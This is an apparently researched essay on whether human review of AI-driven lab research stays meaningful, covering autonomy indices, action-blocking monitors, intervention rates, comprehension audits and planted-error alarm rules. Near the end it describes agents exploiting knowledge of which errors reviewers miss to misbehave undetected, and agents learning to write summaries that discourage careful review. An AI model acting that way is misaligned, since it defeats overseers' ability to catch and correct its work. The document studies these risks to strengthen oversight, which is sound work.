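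Anthropic used this scale to build an index of its own research and development. It drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 task types, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each type, and a separate Claude instance assigned the type a level on the scale.

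In August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Claude had led 1% of the work in March, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), and under 1% in February, according to IT之家. Either way, people were doing or sharing nearly all of the work about half a year earlier, and by August their role in about a quarter of it was only to supervise.

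Human review could most easily become a formality in that quarter, but the index can't show whether it has, because Claude can be leading the work whether the researcher sends back half of its results or accepts them all. The percentage also depends on how Anthropic divides and weights the tasks. People who keep only a tenth of the work may still determine most of the outcome if that tenth includes choosing which model to train.

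Another difficulty is that Claude graded its own role. In an earlier Anthropic study, Claude was nearly always right when it classified an action as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. If it made the same mistake here, the 26% is too low.

### How many agent actions the monitors block

At any one time in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform. Software screened every action before an agent carried it out. The software made more than a billion decisions that month, and about one in 47,000 blocked the action.

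The rate looks tiny partly because an action is a small unit. At that rate, the software blocked at least 21,000 actions in the month, or nearly 700 a day. If blocks were spread evenly, a session with 1,000 actions would have about a 2% chance of including one.

A second monitor reviews what agents have already done. According to IT之家, it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and the roughly 50 with the highest priority go to a person. People read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts and depend on AI to choose them well.

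Neither number measures how often people intervene. A low blocking rate could mean that agents rarely try anything dangerous or that the monitor often fails to detect it. Estimating what people add at this stage would require Anthropic to publish how often the reviewers of those 50 transcripts disagree with the monitor, and what they find in a random sample of the transcripts that no person would normally read.

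### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

The earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), mostly concerns the company's customers. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. Anthropic measured how often users did this and what share of turns they interrupted. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

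Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the share was over 40%. Users also interrupted Claude more often as they gained experience, from 5% of turns at about ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

Anthropic's explanation is that beginners rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step in advance, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and giving up individual approvals may weaken oversight only slightly. Anthropic says in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that people who face constant requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives an approval rate of 93%, which doesn't show how closely users read what they approved.

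The rise in interruptions has other possible causes. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each action. Some people who dislike the tool probably stop using it before they reach 750 sessions, so the two groups probably differ in more than experience. And if experienced users give Claude longer jobs, they have more time to interrupt each turn.

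Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 by their likely reason:

| Why the user interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

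If the first share holds for experienced users, they supplied context or a correction in about 3% of turns. Only the last reason clearly counts as redirection, though some corrections may also have changed the plan.

Counting interruptions also leaves out the times when Claude stops to ask a question. On complex tasks, it asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. In 35% of the stops Claude initiated, it asked the user to choose between approaches. The user's answer could redirect the whole project without an interruption, or it could be a quick "yes" to the first option Claude listed.

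Anthropic looked at tool calls (single actions such as running a program or editing a file) made by agents that customers built on Claude. People had some involvement in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on highly complex ones. Claude tends to overestimate human involvement, so both figures are upper limits.

OpenAI found that people steer more on complex tasks, whereas in this data they are involved less. The results are compatible because the first counts interventions per task and the second measures involvement per action. If a person steps in once during a simple task of 4 actions and 10 times during a complex task of 200, the complex task receives ten times as many interventions, but involvement per action falls from 25% to 5%.

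### Google DeepMind's pull requests

According to Google's October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, agents generated 7.5% of pull requests in April and 11.9% in September. About 88% of changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

Subtracting 11.9% from 100% leaves 88.1%, so the second figure appears to be the remainder of the first rather than a separate measurement. If so, it shows who took part but not what they changed. The 88% would include both an engineer who rewrote an agent's work and one who told it to try again. The other 12% could still include pull requests that a person reviewed and sent back.

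The share of work attributed to AI depends heavily on what counts as AI-generated. In the same month that agents generated 7.5% of pull requests, Google announced that AI had generated 75% of its new code. The two figures may cover different teams, and one counts code while the other counts pull requests. But both could be right if engineers directed AI through most changes and let it work alone on only a few.

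Google also found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. This could be because people still do something essential that agents can't speed up, but it could just as well be because computing power is the main constraint, in which case progress would be slow however much people contributed.

### METR's outside look at Anthropic

METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it studied internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, read employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

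On METR's estimate, AI assistance accounted for 80% of the increase in progress, not 80% of the work. If progress rose from one unit a month to two, AI assistance would account for 0.8 of the extra unit, and progress without it would have been about 1.2 units a month.

The remaining 1.2 units don't measure the human contribution either, because AI might not have produced the other 0.8 without people. If people chose every goal and the agents couldn't have chosen sensible ones, progress without people might have been close to zero. People and AI can both make large marginal contributions because each depends on the other.

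The estimate is also uncertain. The pace was from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when METR included models from other labs. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The report also discloses that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

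Even people with access to the private data can disagree about what it means. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### What a change in the intervention rate can mean

A person may step in because the agent has gone wrong, or step in although the work was fine. The intervention rate combines the two:

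intervention rate = (share of tasks that go wrong × chance a person steps in on those) + (share that go right × chance a person steps in anyway)

Suppose 60 of every 100 tasks are hard, and the agent goes wrong on 60% of the hard tasks and 10% of the easy ones, so 40 tasks go wrong. Suppose also that people step in on 80% of the tasks that go wrong and 10% of those that go right, and that stepping in always fixes the problem. The intervention rate is then 38%.

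The rate could then fall to 24% for at least three reasons. The agents could improve until only 20 tasks go wrong, researchers could give them fewer hard tasks, or tired reviewers could step in on only 45% of the tasks that go wrong.

| Per 100 tasks | At first | Better agents | Easier tasks | Tired reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 60 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Tasks that go wrong | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
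| Wrong tasks that a person fixes | 32 | 16 | 16 | 18 |
| Sound tasks that a person interrupts | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| **Intervention rate** | **38%** | **24%** | **24%** | **24%** |
| Wrong tasks that nobody fixes | 8 | 4 | 4 | 22 |

A rise in the rate is just as ambiguous. If 80 of the 100 tasks were hard, 50 would go wrong and the rate would climb to 45% without anyone paying closer attention, and 10 faulty tasks would get through. If the tasks stayed the same but experienced users stepped in on 95% of the tasks that went wrong, the rate would be 44% and only 2 faulty tasks would get through.

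Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Because success rose, better agents are a more likely explanation for the drop than tired reviewers. However, the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention average covers all sessions, so a growing number of easy sessions could have lowered that average. Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, and could have missed the same errors as the staff. Anthropic later said that Claude's code had been "somewhat worse than human-written code" in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, so staff were intervening less while there was still plenty to correct.

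Interventions per session can also fall because each person runs more sessions. Someone who has time to step in 12 times a day can do so 6 times in each of two sessions or 3 times in each of four. Going from two sessions to four halves the attention each agent gets, even though the person works as hard as before. OpenAI reports that a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once.

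Some human help never appears in these counts. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents became good at solving technical problems, and one team stopped holding them. A colleague there might also have asked why someone was running the experiment at all, and the logs of agent sessions would not show that this question was no longer being asked.

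### Data that would separate the explanations

A lab can tell whether its agents have improved or their tasks have become easier by holding the mix of tasks fixed. That mix changes over time. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* estimates that by May 2026, 70.2% of individual users of its coding agent Codex had given it a task that would take a person more than an hour, a higher share than in December.

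Suppose that in January a fifth of a lab's tasks are long, and people step in on 60% of the long tasks and 15% of the short ones. The overall rate is 24%. By July half of the tasks are long, and people step in on 50% of the long ones and 10% of the short ones. The overall rate has risen to 30%, even though people step in less often on both kinds of task. If only a fifth of July's tasks had been long, as in January, the overall rate would have been 18%.

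Labs already have much of the information for this adjustment. OpenAI groups tasks by how long they would take a person, and Anthropic sorts Claude Code sessions into nine types of work, such as building something new, fixing something broken and planning a change. The labs could publish the intervention rate and the number of tasks for each group. Difficulty can still change within a group, so it would help to give each new model some of the same tasks as the last one.

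To find out whether reviewers are tired, independent experts need to examine a random sample of tasks in which nobody stepped in, because holding the tasks fixed won't reveal it. In each of the table's three cases, 76 tasks in 100 had no intervention. Of those 76, 4 were wrong with better agents and 22 were wrong with tired reviewers. An expert who examined 40 of the 76 would expect to find about 2 faulty tasks with better agents and 12 with tired reviewers. Planted errors would provide a second check, since better agents alone wouldn't make reviewers miss more of them.

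Records of how people spend their time are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how researchers divide their working hours. But reviewers who spend less time checking each piece of work might still be checking enough if automated checks have taken over the routine part. Reviewers also aren't necessarily reading a pull request the whole time they have it open.

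To find out whether experience makes people interrupt more, a lab should follow the same users over time and compare them on similar tasks. It could also test the effect of the default settings by randomly assigning some new users to start with automatic approval on low-risk work. If those users, from their first week, interrupted about as often as experienced ones, the settings would explain more of the difference than experience does.

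Labs would also have to record what each intervention changed. They could label a random sample of interventions as corrections, missing context, redirections or needless interruptions, and replay some of the tasks without the interventions. A team that steps in on 10 of 100 tasks and rescues 8 contributes twice as many successes as a team that steps in on 50 and rescues 4, despite intervening a fifth as often.

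## Testing whether reviewers understand the work

Usage logs record when people stepped in, but not whether they understood the work. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, someone who tells an agent to try again may have found a mistake in its code or only seen a disappointing result. The error in the duplicate filter produced believable results, so only a person who reads and understands the code will catch an error like it. A reviewer who can't explain how the filter decides that two documents match is unlikely to notice that it compares only their first 500 characters.

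A test of understanding can identify reviewers who probably couldn't make a difference, but it can't show that the others did, because the change they reviewed may have been sound or an AI reviewer may have caught the same error.

### What staff report about themselves

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI barely looks at raw code any more. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation, because he has worked on AI for more than fifteen years and helped to develop Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (Selsam, 2026), he writes that the company's researchers are becoming less able and less willing to take "true ownership" of work that models drive. The OpenAI researcher who posts as roon described having no real choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first had written.

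Staff at Anthropic describe something similar. One had written no code for about five months. The employee who lost track of their own work on days when everything broke said that on good days nothing they did seemed to matter. They noticed how little they understood only when something went wrong.

These accounts show that some people at two leading labs rely on work they haven't read, and that at least one of them lost track of it. They can't show how common this is, because Anthropic chose which remarks to publish and Selsam was arguing that AI development is dangerous. Someone who doesn't read code may still understand an experiment well enough from its design, data and results. A lab could learn more by asking a random sample of staff about a particular change they approved last week, but people can misjudge their own understanding.

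### A trial of learning with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested understanding directly. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, a code library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, had access to a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI that asked them to find errors, read code and explain how the library works.

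The programmers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, and one that large would arise by chance alone only about 1% of the time. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer most needs. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The median programmer hit three errors without AI and one with it.

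The group with AI didn't work significantly faster on average. Some people spent several minutes writing a single question to the assistant. However, all 26 people with AI finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 without it ran out of time.

Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
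| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Gradually handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The people who scored 86% and those who scored 39% all had AI write their code, so a lab that tracked only the share of AI-written code couldn't tell them apart. But these groups are very small, and people chose how to use the assistant, so more capable or curious programmers may have asked better questions and would have scored higher anyway.

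The trial measured what people learned about a new tool in about an hour, not whether experienced reviewers lose knowledge they already have. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because agents need less human participation, but they tested only a chat assistant. They also didn't test whether people with low quiz scores miss more errors when they review code. The Microsoft studies suggest these people would miss more, since reviewers there made more useful comments on code they knew.

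### How much a reviewer needs to understand

Nobody can understand every detail of a large codebase. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) argues that the understanding a person needs depends on what they are trying to understand and why. For example, someone who approves a dataset for training needs to know what the code that filters it removes, but not the syntax of every line.

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that oversight requires a minimum level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Below it, people can still approve work but can't responsibly govern it. The threshold consists of three abilities, and strength in one can't make up for the lack of another:

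- Verification is the ability to find contradictions and unsupported steps in work that looks convincing.
- Reconstruction is the ability to work out the reasoning behind the work, under time pressure, after something has gone wrong.
- Boundary awareness is the ability to recognise when to stop or ask for help because evidence is missing or the risk is too high.

A reviewer with all three could question whether the duplicate filter would keep documents that share a header, trace a bad result back to the filter, and refuse to use it on kinds of documents nobody had tested.

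Lin and colleagues want institutions to test these abilities without AI help, because reviewers need them most when the AI is wrong or unavailable. Software engineers might diagnose a planted bug, trace the cause of a past incident, or explain which conditions must always hold for a program to work. A team below the threshold would hand every bug back to an AI.

When AI does the work, a loss of human understanding can go unnoticed for a long time, because the work still gets done and the tests pass. Lin and colleagues argue that more reliable AI doesn't solve this problem, since rarer failures give people less practice at handling them. They also predict that oversight will collapse suddenly once understanding falls below a threshold, but they don't report an experiment that locates one. Oversight might instead decline gradually, with reviewers missing slightly more errors each month. A lab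 would then still need a minimum standard, but would have to set it according to how much risk it would accept.

A reviewer who meets the standard still needs time and attention to use what they know. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how people who use agents must pursue their own goal while granting permissions, checking accuracy and anticipating harm. A test taken without distractions could therefore overstate how well someone oversees four agents at once.

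### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea of a minimum standard into a procedure with consequences, the comprehension audit, in which the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to independent auditors without AI help. The work might be a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the lab trains its models, and may span many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, however much AI wrote.

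1. Auditors select the work. They choose some of it because it is important, new or poorly reviewed, and some at random so that the lab can track trends.
2. They study the code, results and records of decisions without telling the team. They may use AI to prepare, but they must understand the work well enough to question people about it.
3. They notify the team and hold the meeting soon afterwards, so that people have too little time to make up for what they don't know.
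4. At the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. They also have to say if they learned something only after finishing the work.
5. The auditors ask follow-up questions, then give a grade and write a report.

Team members don't each have to know everything, but at least one of them must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. The auditors expect a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the research process, and good familiarity with the findings and analysis. The team doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does if no one in the field knows.

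The grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. A conditional pass means the team has a gap in a less critical area and a deadline for closing it. A team fails if it doesn't understand something important, even if it answers everything else well. The lab must then pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem and the auditors have confirmed the fix. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything and the lab withdraws the affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the pause stays in force during the appeal.

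### The follow-up question

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional case, which they drafted with Claude. A team of five has built a program that trains many versions of a model, scores them, and automatically sends the best one to a queue that other teams use. Agents wrote about 70% of the code. The tests pass, somebody has reviewed every pull request, and the reviews took a normal amount of time.

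The team lead explains the design well, including why the program combines accuracy, a set of regression tests and a safety score into one ranking. An auditor asks what happens when a training run stops early. The lead says the program leaves that run out of the ranking. The auditor asks to see where in the code, and a colleague finds that the program instead fills in missing scores with the median of the completed runs.

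Suppose the program averages the three scores, and the best completed run averages 81. Another run scores 88 for accuracy and then crashes. If the medians that replace its missing scores are 90 for the regression tests and 72 for safety, the crashed run averages 83 and wins, although nobody has measured its safety.

Nobody in the meeting knows whether this has ever happened. The team fails the audit and has to find the answer, correct the scoring, and show that it now understands the program. An AI reviewer might also have found the flaw, but its review wouldn't have revealed that the team lead was wrong about how the program worked.

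Bodkin and colleagues emphasise that every process measure was healthy while this gap developed. The usual measures of tests and approvals did not reveal the problem, but the fictional auditors chose the team because its merged code had tripled while review comments per line had fallen, the same pattern the researchers found in open-source projects.

A pass doesn't guarantee that the work is correct. In a second fictional case, a team passes despite doing questionable research. An engineer sees an unexplained six-point swing in a benchmark result, reruns the benchmark and reports the new result, but can't give the auditor a reason for excluding the first run. The auditors recommend more rigorous analysis but pass the team because the engineer understands what happened and what remains unknown.

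### What a pilot could find, and its cost

By the detection formula given earlier, 22 randomly chosen audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of the lab's work would fail. The lab needs 9 audits if 25% would fail and 45 if 5% would. As before, this assumes independent failures and auditors who never miss one.

A pilot of 22 audits would be better at detecting a widespread problem than at measuring it. If every team passed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 13%. A lab would need about 59 audits in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 30%.

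Bodkin and colleagues estimate that the pilot would occupy two external auditors full-time for three months, or about 1,000 hours in total. That is roughly 45 hours per audit. Lab staff would spend about 150 hours, mostly in meetings attended by four of them, plus the time to train the auditors and give them access to internal systems. This is a small commitment for a leading lab.

The estimate leaves out the time people need to understand their work well enough to pass the audits, which may be the largest burden. Engineers who merge eight times as much code as in 2024 might have to merge less. Bodkin and colleagues intend the audits to counteract the pressure to automate more, so some slowing may be a sign that the audits are working. Lin and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that short, well-targeted checks can often preserve understanding. Such checks would help only if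 reviewers could learn enough from a small part of the work.

### Cramming, weak auditors and blame

A team could study its work after hearing about an audit. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder. Auditors also look for records showing that people understood the work when they approved it, but these are weak evidence if an agent wrote them. Cramming would at least improve the team's understanding of the audited work, but the lab would overestimate how well people understood the work that wasn't audited.

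People may also use AI when they aren't supposed to. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in another pilot with stricter instructions. The researchers then changed recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to check for AI use. Those participants worked online for a flat fee, and engineers in a meeting with auditors would find it harder to cheat.

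Audits could become superficial if the auditors lack expertise, time or access. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to have the technical skills of subject experts and spend several months inside the lab, with a board reviewing their work. Independence may be harder to secure, because an auditor who depends on the lab for income or access has a reason to pass a team that is about to release. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest protection would be mandatory external audits in which the lab can't choose its auditor, but few organisations have the expertise to do them.

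Another objection is that audits would make scapegoats of staff who can't keep up with the volume of AI work. Bodkin and colleagues would make managers responsible for fixing failures and forbid labs from using the results in performance reviews or disciplinary action. Lin and colleagues argue that when a job makes adequate understanding impossible, responsibility should move to whoever designed the job. These rules would help, but some engineers may still guess because saying "I don't know" could delay a release that hundreds of colleagues are waiting for.

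### What a first trial should test

No lab has tried comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules are immature. In their proposed pilot, two auditors would grade each topic separately and should agree at least 90% of the time. But a failing grade in the pilot wouldn't pause a release, so the pilot couldn't show how teams and auditors behave when a release depends on the grade.

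If the auditors found no gaps, the lab couldn't tell whether its staff understood their work or the audits were too easy. It could check by including a few engineers in the audits who had read only an agent's summary of the work, without telling the auditors which ones. If these engineers passed, the audits would be too easy.

The lab could then test whether understanding helps people find mistakes. Before each audit, it would plant errors in changes to the same part of the codebase and record which ones the team caught. If teams that passed the audit caught 40% of the planted errors and teams that failed caught 10%, the grades would help predict who can catch errors. If both caught 20%, a pass would be little evidence that a team would notice a mistake.

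## Using the measurements as an early warning

When reviewers catch fewer errors than before, either the AI has improved or the reviewing has got worse. A lab can usually tell which by comparing the number of catches with the catch rate on planted errors and the number of escaped defects. In the table, "high" and "low" are relative to the lab's own past results, so a catch rate of 30% can be high.

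| Catches in real work | Catch rate on planted errors | Escaped defects | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | High | Few | The AI has improved and reviewers are still alert |
| Few | Low | Few | Oversight is nominal, but little has gone wrong yet |
| Few | Low | Many | Oversight is nominal and errors are getting through |
| Few | High | Many | Reviewers miss a kind of error that the lab doesn't plant |

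Nominal oversight is hardest to detect when few defects escape. In the earlier example of a lab that merges 1,000 changes a month, suppose that with better AI only one serious error a month reaches the reviewer. A reviewer who catches 30% of these errors lets 0.7 a month escape, and one who catches 3% lets 0.97 escape. To detect that difference from escaped defects alone, the lab would need about 180,000 changes under each reviewer, which would take 15 years per reviewer. If the lab adopted a flawed new model in the meantime, ten errors a month might suddenly reach a reviewer who no longer notices them.

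### An alarm rule

Suppose the lab plants 26 errors a month and its reviewers normally catch 30% of them, or about eight. It decides in advance to raise an alarm in any month when they catch three or fewer. If reviewers have the same chance p of catching each planted error, and the catches are independent, the chance of exactly k catches is

C(26, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁶⁻ᵏ

where C(26, k) is the number of ways to choose k errors from 26. Adding the results for zero, one, two and three catches gives the chance of an alarm. The last column shows a stricter rule for comparison.

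| True catch rate | Chance of an alarm at three or fewer | Chance of an alarm at two or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (no change) | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 21% | 8% |
| 15% | 44% | 23% |
| 3% | 99% | 96% |

With a threshold of three, the lab would get a false alarm about once every three years and would almost certainly notice a collapse within a month. With a threshold of two, it would get a false alarm only about once every 12 years, but it would be much slower to notice a moderate decline. If the lab applied the threshold of three separately to 20 teams, it would get a false alarm about every two months, so it should either pool the teams or use a stricter threshold for each.

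The rule also depends on a good estimate of the normal catch rate. A lab that plants 26 errors a month could estimate a 30% catch rate only to within about 18 percentage points after one month, and to within about 7 after six. A lab that can plant only ten errors a month would need almost three months to collect enough for one test.

An upgrade to the AI reviewer could also cause a false alarm. The lab discards any planted error that its automated checks catch, so when those checks improve, the remaining planted errors are harder and human reviewers may catch fewer of them. After each upgrade, the lab should give the human reviewers some errors from the old collection, without the new AI reviewer's comments. If they catch as many of these as before, their skills haven't declined.

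### Detecting a slow decline

Reviewers may also gradually become less careful. If their catch rate falls to 20%, the monthly rule has only a 21% chance of raising an alarm in any one month. Comparing each month with the previous one would detect the decline even less reliably, because each month would look only slightly worse than the last.

The lab can add up small shortfalls in a running total that starts at zero. Each month, it adds 6 and subtracts the number of planted errors that reviewers caught. If the total falls below zero, the lab resets it to zero, and if it reaches 5, the lab raises an alarm. If reviewers catch 5, 4, 6 and 4 errors in successive months, the total goes to 1, 3, 3 and then 5. The lab therefore raises an alarm in the fourth month, even though reviewers caught more than three errors every month.

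At a catch rate of 30%, reviewers catch 7.8 errors in an average month, so the total keeps returning to zero and a false alarm occurs about once in 11 years. If the catch rate drops to 20%, the alarm sounds after five or six months on average. The monthly rule with a threshold of two has a similar rate of false alarms but would take about 12 months to detect the same drop.

The running total is slightly worse at detecting a sudden collapse. If the catch rate fell to 3%, the running total would raise an alarm in the first month about 82% of the time, compared with 99% for the monthly rule with a threshold of three. A lab could reasonably use both, but it should keep the 6 fixed, because lowering it every year to match the latest results would hide the decline.

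### Measures that change before harm, and after it

Planted errors, tests of understanding and time per review can show a problem before a real error does any harm, whereas escaped defects and incidents increase only afterwards. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their proposed metrics are lagging indicators, and that there may be much less opportunity to intervene by the time they look worrying.

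Time per review is the easiest early measure to collect because software already records much of it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that don't get longer as agents' work becomes more complex. They also suggest tracking how often reviewers disagree with the agent and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise.

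Like intervention rates, each of these could change for a harmless reason, so a lab that sees a change should plant more errors in the affected team's work before it concludes anything.

Staff surveys are also quick, but they can be poor evidence. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the staff survey about model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The reasons included the survey's sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions. METR asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier signs of AI progress.

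Escaped defects are still worth counting because they show whether the early measures predict real harm. If experts search all the teams' work equally carefully a year later and find no more escaped defects from teams with low catch rates than from other teams, the planted errors may not resemble the real ones.

### What to do when the alarm sounds

It helps to decide how to respond to an alarm before one occurs, because afterwards managers can easily persuade themselves that the planted errors were unrealistic or that everyone was busy with a launch.

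Most existing proposals don't set a threshold at which a measurement should trigger action. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics but give no threshold for any of them. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds at which its published metrics would lead to limits. Labs do set thresholds for what their models can do. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, cites one from Anthropic for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

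Fixed thresholds are open to reasonable objections. Bodkin and colleagues cite interviews in which AI researchers doubted that anyone could define effective limits for automated research. One thought that the more concrete a limit is, the less it relates to the danger people care about. That objection is weaker against a threshold for reviewers' catch rate, since noticing errors is a large part of what the lab wants from review. The lab can also respond to a crossed threshold by investigating, without immediately stopping all work.

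A lab could commit to the following:

1. As soon as the alarm sounds, changes that could do serious harm need a second reviewer with enough time to read them properly.
2. Within two weeks, the lab plants another 26 errors of similar difficulty. If the catch rate is still 30%, the chance that reviewers catch three or fewer both times is only about 1 in 1,500.
3. If the second test confirms the problem, the lab limits merges to the number that people can review carefully. Experts also re-examine changes approved since the last good result, starting with those that affect model training.
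4. Until the catch rate recovers, the lab stops citing human review as a safeguard in its safety reports.
5. If the rate doesn't recover by a set date, the lab pauses releases that depend on the work, as it would after a failed comprehension audit.

The lab would also have to help its reviewers recover. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss planted errors could take a break, move to different work or retrain. They also recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI to keep the skills they need to judge its output.

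Another useful commitment is to stop training agents on approvals while the alarm is active. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve work that comes with a confident, easily skimmed summary. If the lab treats those approvals as successes, agents could learn to write more summaries that discourage careful review.

A lab shouldn't be able to avoid an alarm by postponing the test. Bodkin and colleagues propose that if an audit meeting misses its deadline, the work is subject to the same restrictions as after a failure until the meeting takes place. A lab could apply the same rule to a month without planted errors.

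### How people could game the measures

Once people know that a number matters, they can improve it without improving the work. Mitchell and colleagues raise this problem, known as Goodhart's law, as a risk of monitoring reviewers.

Comment counts are especially easy to inflate. In the 1,000-change example, a careful reviewer working with the better AI finds a serious error only about once every three months. Between those finds, a reviewer worried about looking unnecessary could request hundreds of clearer variable names. A manager would struggle to tell these requests from honest reviewing, since most honest comments are also about making code easier to read or change.

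Tracking comments takes almost no effort, and having to write one may at least make a reviewer open the change. Asking reviewers to note what they checked would preserve that benefit better than rewarding the number of comments.

Planted errors are harder to game, but people could still warn their colleagues about them. Managers with a bonus at stake might also choose easier errors, which is another reason to have outsiders choose the errors. Reporting only team results would also make it harder to use the data for individual performance reviews, another danger that Mitchell and colleagues mention.

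AI agents could exploit the measures as well. Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent able to predict what a person won't inspect could misbehave without being detected. A record of which planted errors reviewers missed would be very useful to such an agent, so the lab should keep that record where its agents can't read it.

### Laws that require human oversight

Governments often require human oversight without requiring anyone to show that it works. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies covering decisions such as whom to release before trial or which families to investigate for child neglect. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some emphasised that officials could use their own judgement, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that most research contradicted the assumption that people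 can reliably provide this oversight.

London police judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they really were. Some official guidance tried to prevent automatic approval by treating decisions as fully automated if people agreed with the algorithm too often. But Green cites evidence that people usually make decisions worse when they override algorithms, so pressure to disagree could cause more mistakes.

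Green's larger objection is that human oversight can make a flawed system seem acceptable and shift the blame to the person operating it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. A lab could similarly blame an engineer for approving a faulty change, even if the engineer had been given only two minutes to read it.

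Some evidence favors human oversight. Green reports that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Reviewing code also differs from predicting how someone will behave, because a reviewer can run and test the code. Green concludes that governments should have to publish evidence that human oversight works, and win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm, not that they should simply drop oversight. A lab could do the equivalent by publishing its reviewers' catch rate whenever it cites human review as a safeguard.

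The EU AI Act's *Article 14* is more detailed than many of the policies in Green's survey. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
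- stop the system safely

For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, Article 14 requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. It doesn't set a minimum catch rate or require anyone to measure one. Being aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, since Green cites evidence that it persists even after training and explicit instructions to check.

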